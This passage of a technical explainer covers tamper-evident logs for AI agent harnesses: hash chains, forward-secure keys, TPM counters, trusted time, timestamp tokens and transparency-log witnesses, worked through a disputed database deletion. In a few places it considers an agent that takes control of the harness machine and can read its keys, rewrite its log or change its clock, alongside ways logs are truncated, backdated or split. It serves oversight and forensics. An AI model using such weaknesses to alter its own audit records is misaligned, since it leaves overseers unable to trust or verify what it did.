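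How a chain breaks can suggest what happened to the log. The checker in *aiAuthZ* distinguishes a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous digest, and an entry that doesn't match its own digest. A gap suggests a deletion, and a mismatched entry suggests an edit, though a crash or a damaged disk can also break a chain. Missing text doesn't necessarily mean tampering. The *aiAuthZ* chain covers digests of the content, so an operator can erase old content for privacy reasons and the chain still verifies.

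**The chain does not reveal whether entries were removed from the end of a log.** If someone removes entry 3 from the table, entries 1 and 2 still verify, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The last entries before an incident are often the ones an investigator most needs. A closing entry that gives the number of entries would help, but a log that ends in a crash also lacks one, so a missing closing entry does not prove that someone cut the log.

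The number of entries in a log also needs protection, as a flaw in the open-source recorder NovaFabric shows. The recorder packs each agent run into a "capsule" of files that the operator can sign, and keeps a Merkle tree of its signatures (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, *NovaFabric*, 2026). Before version 0.106, it filled an incomplete row of the tree by repeating the last digest, so a log of entries a, b, c had the same root as a log of a, b, c, c. New logs use a root that also commits to the number of entries.

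An intact hash chain also does not guarantee that its entries are true. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications.

### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder can't rebuild a chain that depends on a secret the machine has already erased. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log around this idea in 1998. A journal version followed, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They had in mind a machine that an attacker might take over and that contacts a trusted machine only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that reports to a bank. The two machines share a secret starting key, A(0). To write entry j, the logging machine takes four steps:

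1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from A(j).
2. It adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain, which gives the digest Y(j).
3. It uses A(j) to compute an authentication tag over Y(j).
4. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = hash(A(j)), and erases A(j).

An attacker who takes over the machine after entry t finds only A(t+1). Because nobody can run the hash function backwards, the attacker can't recover earlier keys, and so can't read earlier entries or compute valid tags for altered ones. The attacker can delete entries but can't write replacements. Deleting the last ten entries and continuing from there also fails, because A(t+1) works only for entry t+1. The trusted machine can compute every key from A(0), so it finds the gap when it next makes contact with the compromised machine.

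Schneier and Kelsey also protect the two ends of the log. The trusted machine acknowledges each new log, so nobody can later claim it never existed. To close the log, the logging machine writes a final entry and erases the last key, so an attacker who compromises that machine afterwards can't shorten the log and give it a valid ending.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their log, like any other, can't protect entries written after the takeover. The entry in progress at that moment is also exposed if the machine has not yet replaced its key. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes write-once discs or a paper printout. If the machine has a fast, reliable connection, it might as well send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is written.

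This protects an entry, such as entry 4812, only if the harness wrote it before the agent gained control of the machine. If the agent could already read the harness's keys when the run began, none of the run's entries are protected.

An operator is harder to guard against than an intruder. The scheme relies on the machine erasing its old keys, and an operator who kept a copy of A(0) could derive all the others and rewrite the log. Checking the tags requires the same keys, so the customer would have to trust whoever holds them. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) raised this objection to secret-key logs in general, which outsiders can't verify and which depend on a trusted server. Digital signatures avoid the problem, but Yavuz and colleagues considered the signature-based logs of the time too resource-intensive for both the logger and the verifier.

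### Counters that only go up

A monotonic counter is a counter that can only go up, and it is most useful in hardware that the operating system can't override. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and can keep such counters. The chip also keeps time, and will sign a report of it. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_gettime* and tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*, the manual pages for two commands that read the chip, list what the report contains:

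| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| time | milliseconds since the chip last started |
| clock | milliseconds of powered-on time since someone last cleared the chip |
| reset count | full resets since the chip was last cleared |
| restart count | lesser restarts since the last full reset |
| safe | whether the chip can rule out having reported a higher clock value before |

The program that requests a report can add data for the chip to sign, so a harness could add the digest of its latest log entry. Suppose it did this for entries 4812 and 4813, and the clock values were 500,000 and 500,700 milliseconds with the same reset and restart counts. The chip would then have signed the two digests 0.7 seconds apart with no restart in between. If the second report had a higher reset count, the machine would have restarted, and an investigator could not tell from the clock how long it had been off. Neither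 report gives a date, so the investigator would need a reference time to relate them to the wall clock.

TCG, the industry group that specifies the chip, publishes reference code that allows the clock to be set forward but not back. In Android's copy of the code, the "safe" field becomes "no" after the chip loses power without an orderly shutdown, because the chip may have restarted from an older saved value.

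The clock's rate is less dependable. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. The true gap between the two signatures could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.04 seconds, but their order would still be correct. The paper also notes that a verified timestamp takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. That is fast enough for occasional approvals but too slow for every entry in a busy log.

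Counters can also stop an operator from committing to several versions of a log and later producing only the convenient one, which Roughtime does not prevent. Distributed systems researchers call this equivocation. In *Attested Append-Only Memory* (2007), Chun, Maniatis and colleagues proposed A2M, a small trusted memory that software can add to but not overwrite. A service that runs as identical copies on several machines needs four machines to tolerate one that sends false messages if it has no trusted component, but only three with A2M.

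A later design, TrInc, reduced the trusted part to little more than a counter and a key. Each time the device signs a message, it includes a counter value that it never reuses. Once it has signed entry 4812 with value 4812, the operator cannot get a second version of that entry signed with the same value. If the device also signs its current value on request, readers can tell when entries are missing from the end of the log, as when the counter is at 4900 but the log stops at 4813. An operator could still keep a second log with a second device, so the parties must agree beforehand which device they will accept. The device signs any text it receives, so its signature does not show that an entry is true.

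Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) was meant to provide similar protection inside the main processor. SGX runs a program in an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system can't read or change. But an enclave has to store its files on the host computer, and after a restart the host can return an old copy, which is authentic but lacks the latest entries. Intel provided monotonic counters to guard against this kind of rollback, but they were slow and short-lived. "ROTE: Rollback Protection for Trusted Execution", a 2017 paper that proposed an alternative, reported that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the counter's memory wore out after about a million writes, a limit that a busy log could reach within days.

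ROTE spreads the counter over enclaves on several machines. A restarted enclave gets its latest value from the others before it accepts a saved file, and an update takes only a millisecond or two on a local network. Nimble, a system from 2023, applies a similar idea to cloud services, using small protected programs that each store the latest digest of a log. Other researchers have relied on a service's clients, which keep some data from their last exchange and use it to detect if the service returns in an older state. In a dispute, the customer would want some of these machines or clients to be outside the operator's control.

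### Clocks inside protected processors

Keeping reliable time in an enclave has been as hard as keeping reliable counters. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) reports that Intel's trusted-time function for SGX has been deprecated since 2020. An enclave on recent hardware can read the processor's cycle counter directly, but the operating system can interrupt the enclave and change the counter in the meantime. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trustworthy clocks, reports that existing trusted-time services for protected processors have no secure way to synchronise with outside time.

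That study tested Triad, a protocol in which several enclaves compare clocks and consult an outside time server if no other enclave can answer. Triad's code was not public, so Bettinger and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. Without any attack, the clocks drifted by about 110 parts per million in one run, and one clock drifted by 210 parts per million in another. These rates equal roughly 10 and 18 seconds a day, while NTP allows for 1.3 seconds. After an interruption, each enclave adopted any later time that another enclave reported, so one fast clock could move the rest forward.

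The researchers' own protocol, TriHaRd, which a 2026 networking conference accepted, drops that rule. Enclaves compare clocks but never adjust them to match one another. An enclave gives out the time only while its clock agrees with an outside server and with enough of the other enclaves, and it must repeat the comparison with those enclaves at least every 1.5 seconds. Bettinger and colleagues measured both protocols:

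| Test | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, no attack | drifts by hundreds of microseconds a second or more | within 50 microseconds |
| Several machines, no attack | off by tens of milliseconds to seconds | within 1 millisecond |
| One machine, one clock under attack | loses 93 milliseconds a second | within 130 microseconds |

A clock that lost 93 milliseconds every second would lose the 2.3 seconds at issue in the database dispute in about 25 seconds. TriHaRd's figures assume that an attacker controls fewer than half the machines. The defence also reduces availability, since the enclave under attack could supply timestamps only 60 percent of the time. The researchers ran the attacks only on a single machine. Their test on several machines used rented cloud servers that lacked a hardware feature for detecting interruptions, which they had to simulate.

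Newer processor features, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its cycle counter, even from the host. An operator could run a complete harness inside such a machine, but would then have to trust more code. An agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine could still change the wall clock and the log there.

### Tool calls that run in parallel

Even a log that nobody has tampered with, kept on a perfectly accurate clock, can put events in the wrong order. A model may ask for several tools in one reply, and many harnesses run them at the same time. Suppose tool A finishes 15 milliseconds before tool B, but the harness code handling B writes to the log first. The chain then lists B before A and still verifies, because it records the order in which the recorder accepted the entries.

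NovaFabric keeps its audit log of approvals and policy decisions as a chain of entries. Seyedkazemi Ardebili made programs take turns writing to the log so that the chain could not split in two. Entries therefore appear in the order in which the programs got their turn. NovaFabric also gives each recorded event an identifier that begins with the time, so sorting by identifier gives the order of clock readings. The two orders can differ even without tampering.

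In Lamport's terms, A and B both happened after the model's request and before the harness sent the results back, but neither happened before the other. A log preserves this if it records the start and finish of each call separately and links each call to the request that caused it. NovaFabric's event format has fields for such links. If a log has only a chain, an investigator should not infer much from the order of results that arrived close together.

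Some events never reach the recorder. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric so that, by default, its own errors never stop the agent, so it can lose a record while the agent keeps running. It counts many of these losses in a file inside the capsule, which at least shows that the capsule has gaps.

The signature on a capsule also comes only after the run, and only if the operator has turned signing on. It reveals later edits, but the agent's program can write to the capsule's folder during the run, and the signature would cover an ordinary file changed then just as it covers an unchanged one. NovaFabric's proof of a signature's position among earlier ones has a similar weakness. No outside party has signed or witnessed the tree's root, so the proof by itself shows only that the capsule's records agree with each other.

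### The agent audit trail draft

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format for agents. The current version, from August 2026, is one author's draft, and the IETF's tracker listed Sharif's March version as an individual submission with no formal standing. Each record carries a timestamp, the identifier of the previous record and that record's digest:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N−1)

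A checker recomputes the digests, confirms that each record identifies the one before it, and checks that the timestamps never go backwards. Records don't contain their own digests, so a change to the last record breaks no link, and only the optional signature would reveal it. A session should end with a closing record that contains a digest of all the earlier links and the number of records. The draft recommends that monitoring software add a substitute marked as crash recovery if the closing record is missing, but that label doesn't prove there was a crash.

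The rule about timestamps can raise false alarms. If NTP set the harness's clock back by 2.4 seconds mid-session, the next record could have an earlier time than the last, and Sharif would have the checker report a critical integrity error. A harness could avoid this by repeating the last timestamp until the clock caught up, but those times would be wrong. The rule also doesn't detect a clock that is always three seconds fast.

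For a case like the database dispute, Sharif's most useful addition is a field for each record's phase. "Pre-execution" means the recorder wrote the record before the action ran. For systems the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a pre-execution record before any change to an outside system, with a second record afterwards that should point back to the first. Under this scheme, an approval would identify the deletion it authorised, which entry 4812 does not.

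However, the field is only a label and doesn't prove when a record was written. In the draft's own example, the second record describes a check against a sanctions list. It is labeled "pre-execution" and stamped 14:00:00.150, but it also gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds. The response is stamped 14:00:00.295, exactly 145 milliseconds later. Nobody could have known that duration beforehand, so the record can't have been finished until the check was over. The timestamp doesn't show this because it gives the time of the event, not the time of writing. The format has an optional field for a signed time from an outside authority, which would be independent evidence of when the record was made, but the example record leaves it out.

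A session may not branch, so an agent that splits its work into parallel paths must start a separate session for each path and record the handover in the original one. This avoids a false order between the paths, but an investigator then has only the sessions' timestamps to tell which of two parallel actions came first.

Deleting a record for privacy reasons also weakens the log. A placeholder keeps the record's timestamp and stores its digest so that checkers accept the broken link. Once the record is gone, nobody can recompute its digest, and nothing in the chain confirms that the placeholder's timestamp matches the original.

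### Entry 4812 before entry 4813

Suppose the harness in the database dispute had kept a hash chain, and entry 4813 contained the digest of entry 4812. The text of 4812 must then have been final before 4813 was computed, at least in the version of the log that the operator has produced. This establishes only the order in which the entries were written. The chain would still verify if the harness had sent the delete command first and written both entries a few seconds later, or if the operator had rebuilt the chain from 4812 onwards the next day.

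If both sides had agreed on a hardware counter, and the device had signed each entry as the harness wrote it, they could rule out a rebuilt chain. The harness could still have written entries late, because nothing connects them to the moment when the command left the machine.

The command could have made that connection. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines with separate logs send each other the current digests of their chains, so that each holds a commitment to the other's log. If the harness had attached the digest of entry 4812 to the delete command, and the database server had logged that digest on arrival, the approval entry would have to be older than the deletion, whatever the two clocks showed. The customer could still claim that the harness logged an approval nobody had given, but not that someone wrote the entry after the deletion.

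## Getting a signed date from a timestamping authority

The operator could have sent a digest of entry 4812 to a timestamping authority (TSA) as well as to the database server. A TSA is an outside service that signs digests together with the time. Anyone can later check its signed reply, called a token, without trusting the operator. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual protocol.

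### From digest to token

Stamping an entry takes four steps:

1. The harness computes the entry's digest, for example with SHA-256.
2. It sends the authority the digest, the name of the hash function and, preferably, a nonce.
3. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token.
4. The harness checks that the signature is valid and that the digest, hash function and nonce match its request. It also checks that the signing certificate belongs to the right authority and is still valid.

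The authority never sees the entry. Adams and colleagues forbid it to name the requester in the token or to examine the digest, except to check its length. A token therefore can't show that an entry is true or who submitted it. Adams and colleagues also warn that two tokens for the same data contain the same digest, so an observer can link them. If an entry is short and predictable, an observer could guess its text and confirm the guess by hashing it. A random value in each entry prevents both the linking and the guessing.

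If the authority can't issue a token, for instance because it considers the hash function too weak, it returns an error code. The signature is part of the token, so a refusal is unsigned. An operator who says the authority was unavailable at 14:02 can't prove it with a saved refusal, because anyone could have written that file.

### Reading a token

Suppose the harness had stamped entry 4812 as soon as it wrote it. The token would contain these fields, among others:

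| Field | Token for entry 4812 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | the authority's standard policy | the rules under which the authority issued the token |
| Digest | SHA-256 digest of the entry | ties the token to one exact text |
| Serial number | 90417 | distinguishes the token from all others from this authority |
| Time | 14:02:08.3 | when the authority created the token, in UTC |
| Accuracy | 0.5 seconds | how far the stated time may be from true time |
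| Ordering flag | false | whether this authority's tokens can be ordered by time alone |
| Nonce | a large random number | matches the token to the request |

The time plus or minus the accuracy gives the interval in which the authority created this token, 14:02:07.8 to 14:02:08.8, so the entry existed by 14:02:08.8. The accuracy field is optional, and an investigator who finds it missing has to look for a figure in the authority's policy. The standard also recommends whole seconds where nobody needs finer times, so an operator who expects disputes over fractions of a second should choose an authority that includes fractions in its timestamps.

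A token's serial number has to be unique, but the standard doesn't require serial numbers to increase, so a lower number doesn't prove that a token is older. The serial number mainly helps find the token in the authority's records. The policy may state whether the authority keeps these records.

The nonce matters more to the harness than to a later investigator. For the investigator, an old token for the same digest is still good evidence, since it proves that the entry existed even earlier.

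A token also identifies the authority's certificate by its digest. The 2001 format used SHA-1 for this, and researchers have since found different inputs with the same SHA-1 digest. *ESSCertIDv2 Update for RFC 3161* (Santesson and Pope, 2010) allowed other hash functions. Entrust's *Timestamping Authority overview* lists the newer format for signatures that use SHA-256 or stronger. In a token with the older format, SHA-1 may weaken the link to the certificate, but the digest of the log entry is separate and may use a stronger function.

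### Two tokens in the dispute

Suppose the harness had also stamped entry 4813, "delete sent", and that token shows 14:02:09.0, again accurate to 0.5 seconds. Adams and colleagues give a rule for deciding which of two tokens came first. Without the ordering flag, their times must differ by more than the sum of their accuracies:

time of second token − time of first token > accuracy of first + accuracy of second

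The two timestamps differ by 0.7 seconds, but their margins of error add up to 1.0 second, so the tokens don't establish an order. The authority created the first token between 14:02:07.8 and 14:02:08.8 and the second between 14:02:08.5 and 14:02:09.5, and these intervals overlap. If both timestamps had been accurate to 0.3 seconds, the margins would have added up to 0.6 seconds, and the authority would certainly have created the first token before the second.

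The rule also works for tokens from two different authorities, but the ordering flag applies only to tokens from the same one. An authority that sets the flag guarantees that the times on its tokens always show the order in which it created them, however close together the times are.

Even then, the tokens show only the order in which the authority stamped the entries. The operator could have written entry 4813 first and sent it for stamping second. To show which entry it wrote first, the operator would still need a hash chain or some other link between them.

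The first token is much better evidence against the customer's allegation that someone wrote in the approval afterwards. It shows that entry 4812 existed by 14:02:08.8. If the database server's clock was accurate to within 0.05 seconds, the deletion happened no earlier than 14:02:08.55. Someone adding the approval after the deletion would therefore have had at most a quarter of a second to write it and get it stamped. A program might manage that, but a person could not. If the token's accuracy had been 0.2 seconds, it would have shown that the entry existed by 14:02:08.5, before the deletion. In either case, nobody wrote the entry at 14:03 or the following week, provided the authority was honest and its clock was right.

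The token is also evidence that the harness's clock was ahead. Entry 4812 has a recorded time of 14:02:10.2, but the token shows that it existed by 14:02:08.8. Unless the recorded time is made up, the clock was at least 1.4 seconds ahead when the harness wrote the entry. This supports the result of the NTP exchange at 14:05, which put the clock 2.4 seconds ahead. It also answers the customer's objection that the clock might have been right at 14:02 and that someone moved it forward later. An operator faking the recorded time would have had little reason to choose one that made its own approval look late.

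### Showing that an entry is not too old

A token proves only the latest time at which someone could have completed the entry. To prove the earliest time as well, the harness has to put a fresh public value in the entry before computing the digest. If entry 4812 contained a random number that a public service issued at 14:02:00, the number and the token together would show that someone completed the entry between 14:02:00 and 14:02:08.8.

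The value has to be impossible to guess, and there must be a reliable public record of when it appeared. A share price is a poor choice because if the next price is likely to be one of 500 figures, someone could prepare 500 versions of the entry and keep the one that turned out right. Neither party should run the random-number service, because whoever runs it can know the numbers early. If the service issues a number every minute, the earliest time it proves may be almost a minute before the entry was written.

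A token can itself serve as the fresh value, since nobody can produce the authority's signature in advance without its key. IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* describes a mode in which a program gets a token for a document, places it in the part of the message that the program's own signature will cover, and then signs. The signature must therefore be later than the token.

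In the dispute, the harness could have copied the token for entry 4812 into entry 4813. Entry 4812 would then have to be older than the token, and the token older than entry 4813, regardless of the timestamps' accuracy. This is Lamport's happened-before relation again, with the authority as one of the processes. But the harness would have had to wait for the authority's reply before writing entry 4813 and sending the delete command.

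### Stamping every entry or every batch

A harness can request a token for each entry or gather entries into a Merkle tree and request one for the root. *RFC 4998 ERS* (Gondrom, 2007) uses such trees for long-term archives, where one token covers a group of documents. An archive can later delete one document and still prove the dates of the others. This also suits an operator that has to erase some records for privacy.

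Batches save requests but leave entries unprotected for longer. Until the authority has stamped an entry, whoever controls the machine can still change it and recompute the digests. For an agent whose harness writes two entries a second for an hour, the choice looks like this:

| Schedule | Tokens per hour | Longest wait for a request | Digests in each entry's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 7,200 | none | 0 |
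| Every 10 seconds | 360 | 10 seconds | up to 5 |
| Every 5 minutes | 12 | 5 minutes | up to 10 |

The time the authority takes to reply comes on top of these waits.

A harness can also close a batch after a set number of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues used batches of 100 events when they estimated the cost of committing digests to a public ledger. A busy agent fills such a batch in about a minute, but if the agent makes only one tool call a minute, the first entry waits more than an hour and a half for the batch to close. Setting a time limit as well as a size limit would prevent this. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that more frequent commitments shorten the period in which tampering is possible but never eliminate it.

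The last batch before a crash may never get a token, and it may be the one that matters most. An operator could stamp routine entries in batches but stamp approvals immediately, with the harness waiting for the token before it takes any step that is hard to undo. Stamping on a fixed schedule also helps investigators date a problem. If tokens normally arrive every ten seconds and stop at 14:01:50, something went wrong around then, although a network failure would leave the same gap as deliberate interference.

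### How Sigstore uses tokens

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, depends on timestamps because its signing certificates are short-lived. By the time someone installs a program, the developer's certificate has usually expired. As Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains, the installer has to check that the developer signed while the certificate was still valid.

Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, used to timestamp entries with its own clock. Outsiders couldn't verify that clock, and the log's tree did not cover the timestamps, so someone running the log could have changed them without detection. Rekor v2 dropped these timestamps. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that signing programs now fetch a timestamp token from a separate authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a project that does not sign to the new log unless a timestamping authority is configured.

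Cosign, Sigstore's main signing tool, uses Sigstore's own timestamping authority by default where one is needed. The default settings name the same operator for the authority and the log, so users who want two independent parties have to choose another authority, such as DigiCert's or GitHub's, or run their own.

Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature rather than the software. The token then proves that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Adams and colleagues describe the same check, in which the signer gets a token within minutes or hours of signing, and the verifier confirms that the token's date falls within the certificate's validity period and before any revocation.

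An agent's harness could do the same by signing its log with a key that is valid for only ten minutes and getting a timestamp for each signature. Someone who stole the key a week later could still sign a false log, but could not get an honest authority to backdate the signature to when the key was valid.

### When a token misleads

Network delay can cause errors in NTP, but it can't make a token false. If the request arrives late, the token shows a later time and proves less, but what it proves is still true. The serious failures occur at the authority or in how the operator handles the tokens.

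**Anyone who obtains the authority's private key can create a token with any date.** Adams and colleagues conclude that no token signed with a compromised key can be trusted, including genuine ones from before the theft. They suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which may help separate genuine tokens from forged ones. As an alternative, they suggest that the requester get tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys.

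A dishonest authority can backdate tokens without stealing anything, and the protocol has no equivalent of Roughtime's chain of linked requests to detect this. A contradiction may still expose it. If a record contains a random number issued on Thursday but has a token dated Wednesday, the token is false. A reused serial number would also be a warning sign. The standard lets an organisation run an authority for its own use, but a token from the operator's own authority would add little to the operator's word. EU law gives "qualified" timestamps a special legal standing, but in most disputes what matters in practice is whether both sides trust the authority. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the parties need to agree on an authority beforehand, which a public ledger would make unnecessary.

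An authority may also revoke its certificate, and the effect on old tokens depends on the reason given in the revocation list:

| Reason in the list | Tokens from before the revocation |
|---|---|
| Replaced, closed, changed affiliation or "unspecified" | still valid |
| Key compromise | no longer trustworthy |
| No reason given | invalid |

Under the standard, whether years of tokens remain valid depends on whether the revocation list gives the reason as "unspecified" or gives no reason at all, so an investigator needs the list itself. An expired certificate does not make a token false, but the revocation information may have become hard to find. The operator should therefore save the certificate and a current revocation list with its tokens.

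**The authority's clock may be wrong.** If it is three minutes slow, every token is dated three minutes too early, and an approval written after the deletion could appear to come before it. The accuracy field doesn't help, since it is the authority's own estimate. Sigstore's authority software can regularly compare its clock with well-known NTP servers. Entrust's service stops issuing tokens when its clock error passes a set limit and resumes once the clock is corrected. A gap in the operator's tokens could therefore mean that the authority had stopped issuing them, and an investigator should ask the authority before blaming the operator. A token from a second authority or a Roughtime chain from the same minute would also reveal a large clock error.

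Some operators may store tokens without ever checking them. In Trail of Bits' *rfc3161-client*, a Python library for the protocol, fetching a token and verifying it are separate steps, so a harness can easily do only the first. The operator might then discover after an incident that it had saved months of error messages, or tokens for the wrong digests, and it can't replace them because new tokens can't be backdated. Verification can also be too lenient. The library's example code tries the certificates in Mozilla's list of trusted roots until one works, which shows that the token traces back to a trusted root. The harness should also check that the token comes from the authority the operator chose.

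### Renewing old tokens

A lawsuit may start years after an incident, when the certificate has expired and the cryptography has weakened. Stamping the token again while it is still reliable solves this problem. An early draft of RFC 4998, *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* by Brandner and Hunter (2004), calls for renewal before the algorithms become weak or the certificates become invalid.

Suppose an authority issues a timestamp token for the harness log in 2026, signed with algorithm A. In 2028 the operator gets a second token, signed with algorithm B, over the first. In 2030 someone learns to forge signatures made with A. A court in 2032 can check the second token and conclude that the first already existed in 2028, when nobody could forge it. Without the second token, the court couldn't distinguish the genuine 2026 token from one forged in 2031 and dated 2026.

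This is timestamp renewal, and it requires only the old token. Timestamp renewal is not enough if the hash function weakens, because the old and new tokens would both fit any second text that someone found with the same digest as entry 4812. In that case the archive needs hash-tree renewal, in which it computes new digests of the original records with a stronger hash function and timestamps those together with the old tokens. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, a manual page for the Bouncy Castle cryptography library's tool for such records, lists a separate function for each kind of renewal.

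Hash-tree renewal requires the records themselves. An operator that erases an entry and keeps only its digest can still renew the signature, but can't replace a weak hash function for that entry.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Renewal became more urgent in December 2026. On the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST, which specify newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued by three US government bodies, had confirmed that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use.

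The danger for timestamps is that someone could exploit a weakness in an authority's signature algorithm to forge a token with an old date. This would be like stealing the signing key of every authority that uses that algorithm. Tokens from two authorities would then protect the operator only if the authorities used different algorithms.

The announcement doesn't show that any existing token is false, or that hash functions such as SHA-256 have weakened. It gives no date after which an unrenewed token becomes suspect. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed, and they are withholding the exact timeline of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell when forgery might first have become possible or whether someone else found the weaknesses earlier.

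In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) tried to work out which algorithms were involved. The advisory told organisations to look for certain algorithms, including 256-bit elliptic curves, but did not list RSA, an older signature method. He inferred that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that RSA and the larger curve P-384 might serve for a while. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one of the 256-bit curves, P-256, was broken in the cryptographer's sense of the word.

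Other experts were more cautious. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but this was two days before the companies' statement. NIST (2026) repeated its confidence in the post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian thought this assurance referred only to research Anthropic had already published, but the companies' later statement also covers the undisclosed findings.

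If Valsorda is right, tokens signed with P-256 are at risk, and so are saved Roughtime chains, whose Ed25519 signatures also use a 256-bit curve. Operators can act before this is confirmed by looking up the signature algorithm in each token they hold and renewing the tokens, preferably with a post-quantum signature. Adams and colleagues allow an authority to keep separate keys for different algorithms, so the protocol doesn't prevent this. If no suitable authority offers post-quantum signatures yet, a token signed with RSA would be a reasonable stopgap by Valsorda's reasoning.

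A copy in the other party's files can also help. If the operator sent the customer both tokens when the complaint arrived, the customer can't credibly claim later that the operator forged them after the weakness became known.

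## Publishing log digests in a transparency log or blockchain

A token from a timestamping authority convinces only people who trust that authority. The operator could instead publish its log's digest so widely that nobody could change it afterwards. In the 1990s that meant printing it in a newspaper. Today the usual places are a blockchain and a transparency log, which is a public list that can only grow.

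### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a scheme meant to stop even a dishonest timestamping service from issuing false dates. The service numbers its certificates, and each one includes the document digest and other details from the previous request. Say that Ana makes request 501, the operator makes 502 and Ben makes 503. The operator's certificate contains Ana's digest, and the service tells the operator that Ben came next. If the customer later doubts the date, Ben can produce his certificate, which contains the operator's digest.

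The service can't date a certificate in the future, because the certificate would need details of a request that hasn't arrived yet. It can't backdate one either, because Ben already holds certificate 503, which doesn't contain the new document's digest. The service could cheat only by inventing a chain of certificates so long that the challenger gives up checking. The scheme relies on clients like Ben keeping their certificates.

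A second scheme in the same paper needs no central service. A fixed random-number formula uses the document's digest to select which other clients must sign and date it. A forger would have to find a version of the document whose digest yields only dishonest clients. If half the clients were dishonest and each document needed 100 signatures, that would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

Both schemes show when a document was stamped, which may be long after someone wrote it. Haber and Stornetta saw one exception, where the stamp is part of the event. For example, a telephone switch could require linking information from the previous call before it processes the next one. A harness would work the same way if it couldn't send a command until it had a certificate for the approval.

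In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed joining many clients' digests in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper each day. A challenger can stop checking at the printed root, because libraries keep newspapers on microfilm and a forger would have to alter copies in many places. A client who keeps the document and the few digests on its path to the root can prove that the document existed before that edition, whatever happens to the time-stamping service. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and shows one of its digests in the *New York Times* in 2018.

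### Inclusion and consistency proofs

The operator of a transparency log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs a checkpoint, which states the number of entries and the tree's current root. A log can publish a new root every few seconds, whereas a newspaper gives a date only to the nearest day. Sigstore's Rekor is a transparency log, but the best-known ones belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that lists the certificates websites use to identify themselves.

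An inclusion proof is a Merkle proof that an entry is in the log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, is a proposed standard that the IETF published in June 2026. Under this standard, the log signs the inclusion proof and returns it as a receipt, which anyone with the log's public key can check offline.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Imagine a log with six entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. The proof consists of three digests:

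- A, for entries 1 to 4
- B, for entries 5 and 6
- C, for entries 7 and 8

Joining A and B gives Monday's root. Joining B and C, then joining A to the result, gives Tuesday's root. Both calculations give the correct roots only if Monday's six entries remain unchanged and in order at the start of Tuesday's log.

In Certificate Transparency, software usually accepts a log's signed promise to include an entry. Valsorda notes that clients of newer logs check the inclusion proof instead. An inclusion proof is better evidence for an incident investigation, because a signed promise doesn't show that the log added the entry.

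### Witnesses

A dishonest log provider could pass all these checks by keeping two trees, showing the operator one that contains the approval and the customer one that doesn't. Each tree would be consistent with its own earlier versions. Researchers call this a split view, a form of the equivocation that hardware counters are meant to stop.

Witnesses make a split view difficult. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes them as outside parties that check that logs are append-only. A witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted and requests a consistency proof to the next one. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its signature, which the specification *tlog cosignature* calls a cosignature. Once a witness has accepted one tree, the log can't get its signature on a conflicting one, because no consistency proof connects the two. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026),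 which describes similar logs for users' encryption keys, calls such a fork permanent and easily detectable.

If the operator and the customer relied on entirely different witnesses, the log could show each group a different tree, called a split view, without anyone comparing the two. Clients therefore require signatures from a quorum, a minimum number of witnesses on a list that both parties must share. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, any two quorums have at least three witnesses in common, so a split view would need at least three dishonest witnesses.

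Witnesses check only that new entries are added to the log without changing old ones, not that the entries are true. The public witness network is also young. The Transparency.dev team runs public witnesses for testing and was still preparing one for production use.

### Registering agent actions with SCITT

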